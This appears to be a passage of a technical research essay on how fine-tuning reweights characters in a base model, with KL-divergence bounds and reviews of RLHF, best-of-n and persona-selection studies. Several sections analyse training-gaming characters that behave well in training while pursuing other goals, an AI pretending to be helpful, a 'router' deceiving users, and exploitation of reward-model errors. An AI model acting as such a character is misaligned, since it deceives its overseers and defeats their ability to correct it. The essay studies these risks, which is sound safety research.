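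Fine-tuning multiplies each character's weight, before normalization, by the average of exp(reward/β) over its texts, so two characters with the same average reward can gain different amounts of weight. Suppose β is 0.1, and one character always earns a reward of 0.5 while another earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The steady character's weight is multiplied by e⁵, about 148, and the erratic one's by about 11,000. Fine-tuning therefore favours characters for their best texts more than for their typical ones. After tilting, the erratic character earns the full reward more than 99.99% of the time.

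The theorem also applies to each prompt separately. The optimum could favour one character on coding prompts and another on medical questions, and a prompt that never came up in training has no reward to tilt the base model's distribution. Training on code can change how a model discusses ethics only if the network uses the same weights, or at least linked ones, for both. That is an empirical claim about how networks generalise, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

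### The most that one character can cost

Suppose fine-tuning turns the base model into character c alone, without altering the character. The mixture contains p_c with weight w_c and none of the other terms is negative, so π₀(x) ≥ w_c p_c(x) for every text. The ratio p_c(x)/π₀(x) is then never more than 1/w_c, and neither is its logarithm ever more than log(1/w_c). Averaging over the character's texts gives

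$$\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x p_c(x)\log\frac{p_c(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w_c}.$$

The bound has no term for the length of the text. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves the same inequality for a predictor that guesses a sequence one symbol at a time, with the divergence summed over any number of steps.

If fine-tuning selects a character with prior weight 1/1,000 in the base model, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 6.9 nats, however long the conversation. That averages at most 0.14 nats per token over a 50-token reply, 0.014 over 500 tokens and 0.0007 over 10,000. The average shrinks because the base model also conditions on the text so far. At the start, its predictions blend many possible writers. Each token in the character's manner shifts them towards that character, and once the text leaves little doubt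 about who is writing, the two models' next-token predictions are nearly the same. A new conversation starts without that evidence, so the models diverge again at the start of each one.

The bound is exact only if no other character would have written any of the same texts. When a user asks for the capital of France, almost every character who answers gives the same answer, so the divergence is close to zero.

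The inequality also puts an upper bound on the prior weight of any component of the base model identical to the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model diverges from its base by 50 nats, that weight is at most 2 × 10⁻²². If the total divergence keeps rising in proportion to the length of the text, the fine-tuned model isn't any one of the characters in the mixture.

An assistant that doesn't exactly match any character in the base model's mixture may still be close to one. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives a more general bound that covers this case. The divergence of any distribution from a mixture is at most its divergence from a chosen component plus log(1/w), where w is that component's weight. For example, an assistant that differs by 0.05 nats per token from a character with weight 1/1,000 would diverge from the base model by at most 32 nats over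 500 tokens. Of this, 6.9 nats come from selecting the character and 25 from changing it, and only the contribution from changing it grows with the length of the text.

### An aligned character and a training-gaming one

People who study scheming worry about a case with two characters. One is aligned. The other is training-gaming, meaning that it behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. If their prior weights are, for illustration, 1/100 and 1/10,000, becoming the aligned character requires a KL divergence from the base model of at most 4.6 nats, and becoming the training-gaming one requires at most 9.2.

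If both earn the same reward on everything they write, their factors of exp(reward/β) are equal and cancel, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 for the aligned character at any β. Now suppose the training-gaming character earns 0.1 more, with β at 0.02. Its weight grows by an extra factor of e⁵, about 148, which turns the odds into about 1.5 to 1 in its favour. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| β | Extra factor from 0.1 more reward | Odds after training |
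|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 37 to 1 for the aligned character |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 14 to 1 for the aligned character |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5 to 1 for the training-gaming character |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 220 to 1 for the training-gaming character |

The rarer character becomes more probable than the other once its advantage in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the prior odds. With prior odds of 100 to 1, that threshold is 0.092 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, an advantage of 0.005 is enough. So when the penalty is weak, a small, consistent difference in reward can outweigh even these prior odds.

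A reward model scores text, so one character can get a higher reward than another only by writing different text. It might flatter a rater, or exploit a mistake in a test that the aligned character would have reported. The dangerous rows of the table therefore describe training runs in which the two characters' texts differ, and in principle a reader could notice the difference.

If the aligned and training-gaming characters write identical text on every training prompt, p_c(x) is the same for both. Their log-ratios to the base model are then also the same, so neither an observer nor KL divergence on that text can tell them apart. The bound of 9.2 nats does not help either. The training-gaming character's divergence on those prompts is at most 4.6 nats, because the aligned character was already likely to write the same text. The rewards are also equal, so neither term in the objective changes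 the odds between the two characters, and those odds depend only on the prior.

Odds of 100 to 1 don't remove the rarer character either. Wolf and colleagues prove that if an ill-behaved component has any positive weight, some prompt will make the model behave like that component, as long as the average divergence per sentence between its text and the rest stays above some minimum. This again follows from Bayes' rule. If each sentence of a prompt favours the ill-behaved component by 2 nats, five sentences supply 10 nats, enough to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1. A training-gaming character that writes exactly as an aligned one would doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any prompt will expose it.

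### The persona selection model

In the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues apply this picture to real assistants. They claim that:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters. Implicit in it are hypotheses about the one labelled "Assistant", who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training, their word for all the training after pretraining, updates that distribution. Each training episode counts as evidence about the assistant.
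3. The outcome is still a distribution, so chance and the context of a conversation continue to affect which version of the assistant appears.
4. The assistant's traits are a key determinant of what the system does, so a good way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the assistant would do.

According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the *persona selection model*, post-training refines the assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas". This refinement corresponds to the two factors in the formula above, a new weight and a tilted character.

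However, the evidence in the second claim is different from reward. When developers train on a prompt and a response, each character's weight gets multiplied by the probability that it would have responded that way. If one character makes every demonstration just 1% likelier than another does, exact updating on 1,000 demonstrations multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 21,000. Exact updating would thus overwhelm almost any prior between characters that give the training responses different probabilities, but it wouldn't change the relative odds of characters that give them the same probabilities. Real training needn't follow Bayes' rule this closely, but the calculation suggests that the prior matters most for traits on which the training data provides no evidence.

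This view helps explain some odd results. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of German replies, yet the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin. The statements seem to have served as evidence about how the character talks. The same reasoning could also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of misconduct produces a broadly malicious assistant.

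In another example, someone asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and the researchers started its private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the goal probably came from characters in the pretraining data.

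Further evidence comes from *persona vectors*, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such directions from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the fully post-trained model. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses traits learned in pretraining. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning reuses whole characters, because fine-tuning could assemble a new character from old traits. The result also gives no estimate of any character's prior weight.

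The missing weights are a general weakness of the persona selection model. Without an independent estimate of the prior, researchers can often find a character after the fact that would explain whatever the model did. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

### How much the characters leave out

Marks and colleagues consider the view that fine-tuning is simply conditioning, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

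One of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user's message that offered a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 versions with different tasks, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Because the words to be predicted belonged to the user, the assistant's preferences should not affect a pure character simulator's prediction of the coin flip.

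Several explanations fit, including that the assistant's traits may have leaked into every character the model writes, or that the network itself may have acquired preferences that mirror the assistant's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals of its own. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and only the characters have goals. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, with alien goals of its own, and it plays the assistant only as long as that serves those goals. They think the present evidence gives little reason to prefer one view over another.

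An intermediate possibility, called a router, makes it especially hard to judge a system by its characters. Suppose a model has two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice in general and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users although neither character is dishonest, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice isn't answering. In the mixture, this switching means that the weights depend on the prompt, which examining each character separately would miss.

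More reinforcement learning may also make the persona selection model less accurate. Networks that start from random parameters can learn superhuman chess and Go with no human examples, so their ability to pursue a goal can't come from characters in a text corpus. Marks and colleagues expect a massive increase in post-training to give language models more opportunity to develop goals in this way. They did not notice the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

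### Skills that no character had

Assistants can do things that no one in the pretraining data could do. Marks and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's syntax for tool calls, the exact format Claude uses to have another program carry out a task. They say the network learns a new fact about the assistant, that the assistant knows this syntax, and continues to simulate it as a character.

That may well describe the assistant correctly, but it goes beyond the mixture. Reweighting cannot raise a weight that starts at zero. A neural network gives every string some probability, so a character who happens to use the syntax has a nonzero weight, but the divergence from selecting that character can be large. Suppose the format opens with five tokens, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance under the base model. The first tool call then adds 34.5 nats, five times the most that selecting a character with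 weight 1/1,000 can add. Most of the divergence would come from punctuation, which has no bearing on the assistant's goals.

Researchers have not settled how often fine-tuning teaches a model something new rather than drawing out what was already there. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. They also cite Donoway and colleagues, whose small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The mixture is a better guide to an assistant's manner and values than to its skills, because pretraining text includes people with every sort of manner and value.

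### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

Even if the mixture is accurate and training is exact conditioning, developers may not know which condition they have imposed. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a model fine-tuned to be helpful. It might be the base model conditioned on "This is a very helpful AI", on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or only on the text being helpful, whoever wrote it. All three are consistent with a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues add that this ambiguity remains for essentially any condition developers aim for.

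As in the case of identical training text, an AI that pretends to be helpful well enough writes what a helpful AI would write, so the reward leaves their relative odds as they were after pretraining. Neither more training of the same kind nor a different β helps. Developers could add prompts on which the two would behave differently, but a pretender that recognises those prompts as training would keep pretending.

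The way pretraining text portrays AI systems therefore matters a good deal. Hubinger and colleagues advise against explicitly training a model to act as an AI, because the model will then predict what an AI would do. Marks and colleagues observe that a model learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI, and that fiction offers it bad examples such as HAL 9000. Stories about machines that seem helpful but turn out to have other plans are common, so a model trained on them may give substantial weight to a character that only pretends to be helpful.

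### Changing the prior

If the prior decides these cases, developers can try to change it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixes of text, some without naturally occurring discussion of AI and others with added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. According to Marks and colleagues, more descriptions of bad AI behaviour in pretraining led to a worse assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of good behaviour led to a better one.

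Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further and wrote the desired character into the pretraining data. They began with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. Another language model then added a first-person reflection at a random point in each of about 51 million documents, roughly 10% of the corpus, commenting on the preceding text in light of the constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. Each followed a special marker that later also introduced the assistant's replies.

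The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One was pretrained normally, and another without the harmful documents. The other three were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, only in its last stage, or in both. All five were then fine-tuned with supervision on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the replies expressed the desired character.

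The team tested the models with 678 questions, each offering four courses of action of which one followed the constitution, and with moral dilemmas in which at least one of two options was a risky act such as deception. For the model that met the reflections throughout pretraining and the ordinary one, the results were:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution questions, reflections throughout | 52.1% | 66.7% |
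| Constitution questions, ordinary pretraining | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| Lead of the model with reflections on risky choices | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

The team asked the questions differently before and after fine-tuning, so only comparisons between models at the same stage are meaningful. On the constitution questions, the difference between the models before fine-tuning could have been due to chance.

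If the model is a mixture of characters, the gap should appear late. Raising a character's weight from 1/10,000 to 1/100 changes less than 1% of what a base model writes, so a test of the base model would barely detect it. But the character's odds are about a hundred times higher when fine-tuning begins to select among characters. Fine-tuning also has to select the right character. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary replies to the same prompts, the advantage on the dilemmas didn't appear. They call the necessary match between fine-tuning and character "persona binding".

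In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with reflections throughout pretraining still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. The ordinary model had never seen those articles, so that was expected, but the other model's 21% shows that something learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant.

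One result fits the Bayesian picture badly. The model that met the reflections only in the last stage trained on exactly the same tokens as the model that met them throughout, yet it did no better than the ordinary model on the dilemmas. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in whatever order the evidence arrives. If the order matters this much, a prior weight depends on how a network learned as well as on what it read. (For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the last stage was enough.)

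The gains were also uneven. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the lead on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but they have results for only two sizes, and their error bars leave out the variation between training runs. The ordinary model did best on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to modify the AI. That category is close to what people fear from a training-gaming character, so the overall improvement isn't a reason to worry less about such a character.

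Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Fine-tuning on replies that expressed the desired character, rather than on ordinary replies, improved all three of their alignment measures in the ordinary model too, and the only post-training they tried was a single supervised pass. It is unknown whether the character would survive reinforcement learning. They also measured choices and refusals, not divergences, so the experiment does not show how many nats closer the new prior brought the base model to the assistant.

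## What measured divergences say about the cost of reaching an assistant

A divergence of 10 or 100 nats means little without something to compare it with. One useful comparison is best-of-n sampling, which changes a model's output without any training. A program draws n replies to the same prompt, scores each with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the divergence of the result from the original model with a formula that depends only on n:

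$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Replies drawn | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

Each possible reply has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's replies that score below it. A random reply is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n replies has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n replies, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

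The derivation assumes that no two replies tie and that no single reply has a noticeable probability. Long, varied replies nearly meet these assumptions, but short factual answers don't, so for them the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has just two replies to a question, each with probability one half, the best of 16 is almost always the better one, so the divergence is 0.69 nats, well below the 1.8 in the table.

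The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. If we lay the replies along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each taking up a length equal to its probability, then choosing a random point on the line chooses a reply. The formula gives the exact divergence for the points. Keeping only the reply discards the point's position within its segment, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence.

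The KL divergence does not depend on the length of the replies, because the program selects among finished ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 from a base model reads like a good assistant's, and the reward model always scores such replies highest. The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies will then read like a good assistant's 63% of the time, and the divergence from the base model will be at most 5.9 nats, whether the replies have 50 tokens or 5,000.

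### Reward and the square root of KL

The best-known measurements of divergence during reinforcement learning were made in 2022, on models far weaker than today's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used RLHF to train assistants of up to 52 billion parameters, based on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses.

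Bai and colleagues report that the divergence from the starting model was typically below 100 nats. They capped responses at 128 tokens in most runs, so 100 nats would be about 0.8 nats per token on a full-length response. Their KL penalty used β = 0.001, which reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points at such divergences. A 0.1-point difference in reward corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

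For much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by supposing that training changes the model only slightly. A small change of size ε then alters the reward in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to ε² because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. They conclude that most of training stays in this small-change regime.

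A large change can produce the same curve, though. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting that distribution by exp(reward/β) raises its average by σ²/β without changing its width. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is exactly σ√(2·KL) at any β. In this case, the Bayesian optimum would produce a straight line against the square root of the KL divergence even at 100 nats, where the gain would be about 14 standard deviations.

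Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on a subset of what it already did. They tentatively suggest that the straight part of the curve might mark the second case, which would let anyone tell the two apart from a training log. But the straight line is weak evidence that the model is only being focused, because any smooth, small change produces one, including the first steps towards a new skill.

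Another of their comparisons suggests that selection could account for a good deal. Very roughly, their final models did as well with crowdworkers as the best of 64 samples from an assistant trained without reinforcement learning, or somewhat better. They put the KL divergence of best-of-64 sampling at log 64, or 4.2 nats, while the fuller formula gives 3.2. Both figures are small compared with a ceiling of 100.

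### Reinforcement learning spends more

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI studied the gap between the two methods. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before its mistakes outweigh the benefits. Measuring this would normally take a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

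The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. The logarithm in the second formula makes the decline under reinforcement learning more gradual.

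Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The second formula fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it again. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's model, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

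One reason a model can run up divergence without getting better is that some changes have no effect on the reward. Imagine a response with 20 places where the starting model chooses evenly between two equally good wordings, such as "for example" and "for instance". If training happens to settle every one of those choices, the divergence rises by 20 × 0.69, or 14 nats. That is more than the best of 60,000 samples would cost, and no reader would say that the assistant had acquired a different character. (The opposite can happen too, since Gao and colleagues note that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.)

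### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached. A penalised run that settled at a given divergence had the same gold score as an unpenalised run passing through it, so the penalty acted like stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, but this only widened the gap between the two scores. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

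They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model, which slowed the growth of the divergence even with no explicit penalty. Models with equal gold scores can still differ in manner or motive, because the score is a single average.

Still, the result suggests looking at the divergence a run ended with rather than its β. Gao and colleagues also found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL budget can therefore be informative when the method and reward model are fixed.

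### These runs began with an assistant

The figures so far measure distance from a model that was already trained as an assistant, not from a base model. Gao and colleagues started every run from a model that had already trained for two passes through the InstructGPT demonstrations, and Bai and colleagues started from one that already wrote as a helpful assistant. The 10 nats in one case and the ceiling of 100 in the other therefore describe how far an assistant moved as it was trained to score higher on a reward model. Most of the change that a user would notice, from continuing documents to answering questions, had happened before the starting point of these measurements.

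That first step can require only a prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. Two of the researchers had written these conversations without much planning. With this prompt, a base model of 52 billion parameters behaved as a polite and useful assistant without any change to its parameters.

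The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though the assistant in the example conversations never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the "personality" that the prompt gave the model. One would expect this behaviour if the conversations had picked out a character with traits beyond those they showed.

One example conversation gave most of the benefit of the full prompt. Contractors comparing responses from the 52-billion-parameter model preferred the version prompted with one conversation 47% of the time and the version prompted with all fourteen 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues left out a model with no prompt because it would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of its turn. So a large part of the first step may be learning to take turns in a conversation.

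The divergence needed to reach an assistant depends on how often the base model would already write as any such assistant. If it did so in one text in a million, the divergence needed would be at most 13.8 nats. The probability of the prompt's exact wording gives a figure a thousand times larger. If the base model finds each word about 3 nats unlikely, a round figure for illustration, it would write the prompt's 4,600 words by chance with a probability of e^−13,800. Nearly all of those 13,800 nats come from the exact wording, and another set of conversations would have worked just as well.

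### Measuring the first step with context distillation

A long prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues trained its effect into the parameters. They call this context distillation. It works as follows:

1. Put the prompt before a piece of ordinary text. Half the text came from the pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange.
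2. Run the base model and record its predictions for every token after the prompt. To save space, they kept the 50 likeliest tokens at each position and lumped the rest together.
3. Show the model in training the same text without the prompt, and adjust its parameters to reduce the KL divergence between the recorded predictions and its own.

Distillation trains a model to imitate one that has the 14 conversations in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations would have a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with counting. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list learns that texts tend to contain the list and doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64.

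Before the first update, the model in training is still the base model, so the loss is the per-token KL divergence of the prompted base model from the unprompted one, apart from a small error from lumping the rare tokens together. As long as both models are the same size, a developer who logs the loss from the start measures the first step without extra work. However, this loss is an average over web documents and forum answers, while the quantity of interest is the divergence on replies that the assistant writes.

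Bai and colleagues used the same technique, with 350 million tokens, to produce the starting model for their reinforcement learning. The 52-billion-parameter model's loss became very low, so it could reproduce almost all of the prompt's effect. In the earlier work, however, contractors had preferred the prompted model to the distilled one by about 53% to 47%.

The evidence from prompting suggests that the first step from a base model to an assistant requires little KL divergence, at least for an assistant like those of 2021. If a page of example dialogue can bring out the character, the probability the base model gives it after a suitable opening can't be astronomically small.

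### A scale for whole models

Measurements on finished models seem to show the opposite. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares 66 publicly available fine-tuned models with the models they came from. It also measures several other kinds of difference by the same method, so their sizes can be roughly compared. "Type" in the table means a family such as Llama 2 or Mistral, and the last column converts bits per byte to nats for a text of average length in the paper's sample.

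| Models compared | Median (bits per byte) | Nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 7 |
| Same design and data, different random seeds | 0.12 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 | 270 |
| Model and its 8-bit version | 0.44 | 300 |
| Random pair of the same type | 0.95 | 640 |
| Random pair from all types | 2.2 | 1,480 |

Kishino and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a relatively small but not negligible change, smaller than the usual difference between two models of the same type. For comparison, they estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte. The fine-tuned pairs had a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte but a mean of 1.5, so a few must have moved very far.

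At the median rate, a response of 2,000 bytes (about 350 English words) would diverge by about 550 nats. Taken at face value, even the 270 nats for a shorter text would mean that the fine-tuned model's prior weight in the base model was below 10⁻¹¹⁷. That is hard to reconcile with a base model that starts acting as an assistant after one example conversation.

Some of the discrepancy comes from the texts used for the measurement. They are 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. Neither model wrote them, and few resemble an assistant's replies. The measurement shows how differently two models predict documents, and fine-tuning can change those predictions a great deal without affecting how the assistant answers.

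Kishino and colleagues' measure also doesn't depend on which model is named first. For each text, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and they estimate the divergence as half the variance of that number across the texts. When the two models are close together, this is a reasonable approximation to the KL divergence in either direction. But 270 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of 23 nats across texts, and the approximation is doubtful at that size. The estimate also leaves out any shift common to all the texts, so it would be zero if fine-tuning lowered every text's log-probability by exactly 50 nats.

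In more than twenty of the 66 pairs, the "base" model had already been fine-tuned. Several of these pairs start from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already an assistant. The fine-tuned models include specialists in medicine and in Chinese or Italian as well as general assistants. So the median of 0.40 is typical of fine-tuning of all sorts, and we can't treat it as the divergence that results from turning a base model into an assistant.

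I put the most weight on the row for 8-bit versions, which are made by quantization. Quantization stores a network's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, and nobody does it to change a model's character. Yet it moved the typical model slightly further on this scale than fine-tuning did. The shifts were almost parallel among the eight Llama 2 models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), so they weren't random noise. Because saving memory moves a model about as far as turning it into an assistant, this scale mostly measures something other than character.

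### Why the total can exceed the price of selection

The log(1/w) bound for selecting a character of prior weight w applies only to the character's divergence from the base model, which is measured on text the character writes. The base model's divergence from the character has no such limit. For example, a pure assistant might assign each token of a legal contract a log-probability half a nat lower than the base model does. Over a contract of 10,000 tokens, the base model would then diverge from the assistant by 5,000 nats, even if the assistant's divergence from the base model never exceeded 7. Documents from the Pile resemble a base model's writing much more than an assistant's, so measurements on them tend to include differences of this unbounded kind.

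Besides selecting a character, fine-tuning changes the model's favourite phrases, formatting, facts and skills. In a long response, the divergence from these small changes can easily exceed the divergence from selecting the character.

A divergence of several hundred nats is therefore compatible with an assistant that was easy to find in the base model. Measuring how much of the divergence came from choosing the character would require sampling the assistant's own replies and tracking how the log-ratio accumulates over each one. A sharp rise over the first few tokens with little change afterward would suggest that training selected a character already in the base model, while a steady climb would suggest that training altered the character or its prose.

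### How training code estimates the divergence

That kind of measurement needs an estimator, and two are common. Let r be the probability of a sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The estimator K1 is −log r, and K3 is r − 1 − log r. K3 is never negative and usually fluctuates less than K1.

Both estimators are right on average, so neither formula by itself biases a log. Suppose the trained model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the reference model gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.693 for the first token and −0.405 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.095. Averaged over tokens sampled from the trained model, each estimator gives 0.144 nats, which is the true divergence.

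Tang and Munos showed that the estimate can give the wrong gradient when code uses it to train the model. A model can lower its average divergence by sampling different texts, or by changing the probability of a given text and so the estimate for it. The correct gradient has a part for each. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that code which subtracts the estimate from the reward uses only the first part, and code which adds it to the training loss uses only the second. With K1 the second part averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, while the other three combinations of estimator and placement do not.

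Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using each combination at several strengths of penalty:

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct on average | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero on average | sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | biased | stable |

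GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of answers to each question against one another, made the last combination popular. It is now among the most widely used algorithms for training on problems with checkable answers. Its form of the penalty was stable, but models trained with the correct gradient did better on mathematics and other tasks.

The logged divergence can accurately measure how far the model moved even when the β in the same paper is misleading about where the training was heading.

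The logged divergence can be biased when the samples are out of date. To save time, developers often have one set of machines generate responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from a version some steps old. Averaging K1 or K3 over them doesn't give the current model's divergence unless the code reweights the responses to correct for the difference.

### Keeping, shrinking or dropping the penalty

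Developers currently disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilise training on out-of-date responses, which is a practical reason to keep it. DeepSeek kept a penalty for R1-Zero but regularly updated the reference model, and several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert lists have dropped the penalty. Gao and colleagues had already gone without one in nearly all their runs in 2022, and Bai and colleagues doubted that theirs did anything.

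Developers have less reason to keep the KL penalty when training reasoning models. When a program can check the answer to a problem, training doesn't need a learned reward model, whose errors the language model could exploit as it drifts from the base model, although the check itself may have loopholes. The penalty then mainly protects fluency and general skills, and it discourages divergence even when that would increase the reward.

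Even when training keeps a KL penalty, the penalty may measure divergence from a model that was already an assistant, as it did in the runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shah and colleagues call the reference model in their objective the "base model", but in those runs it had completed full assistant training before the mathematics training began. A divergence of zero would therefore mean only that the run had not changed the assistant.

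## Whether training settles on the closest character that earns reward

A model's distance from its starting point helps predict its character only if training prefers nearby solutions to distant ones. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Several different characters would earn a high reward in training.
2. Training reaches whichever of them is nearest to the starting model.
3. KL divergence is the right measure of nearness.

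If all three hold, a developer could rank the high-reward characters by their divergence from the starting model and expect training to produce the one with the lowest divergence. If the second fails, the ranking doesn't help predict which character training produces.

Different characters can earn the same reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Either goal, collecting the coin or running to the right, would have earned full reward in training. Likewise, a language model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues whatever its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

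### Less forgetting at the same accuracy

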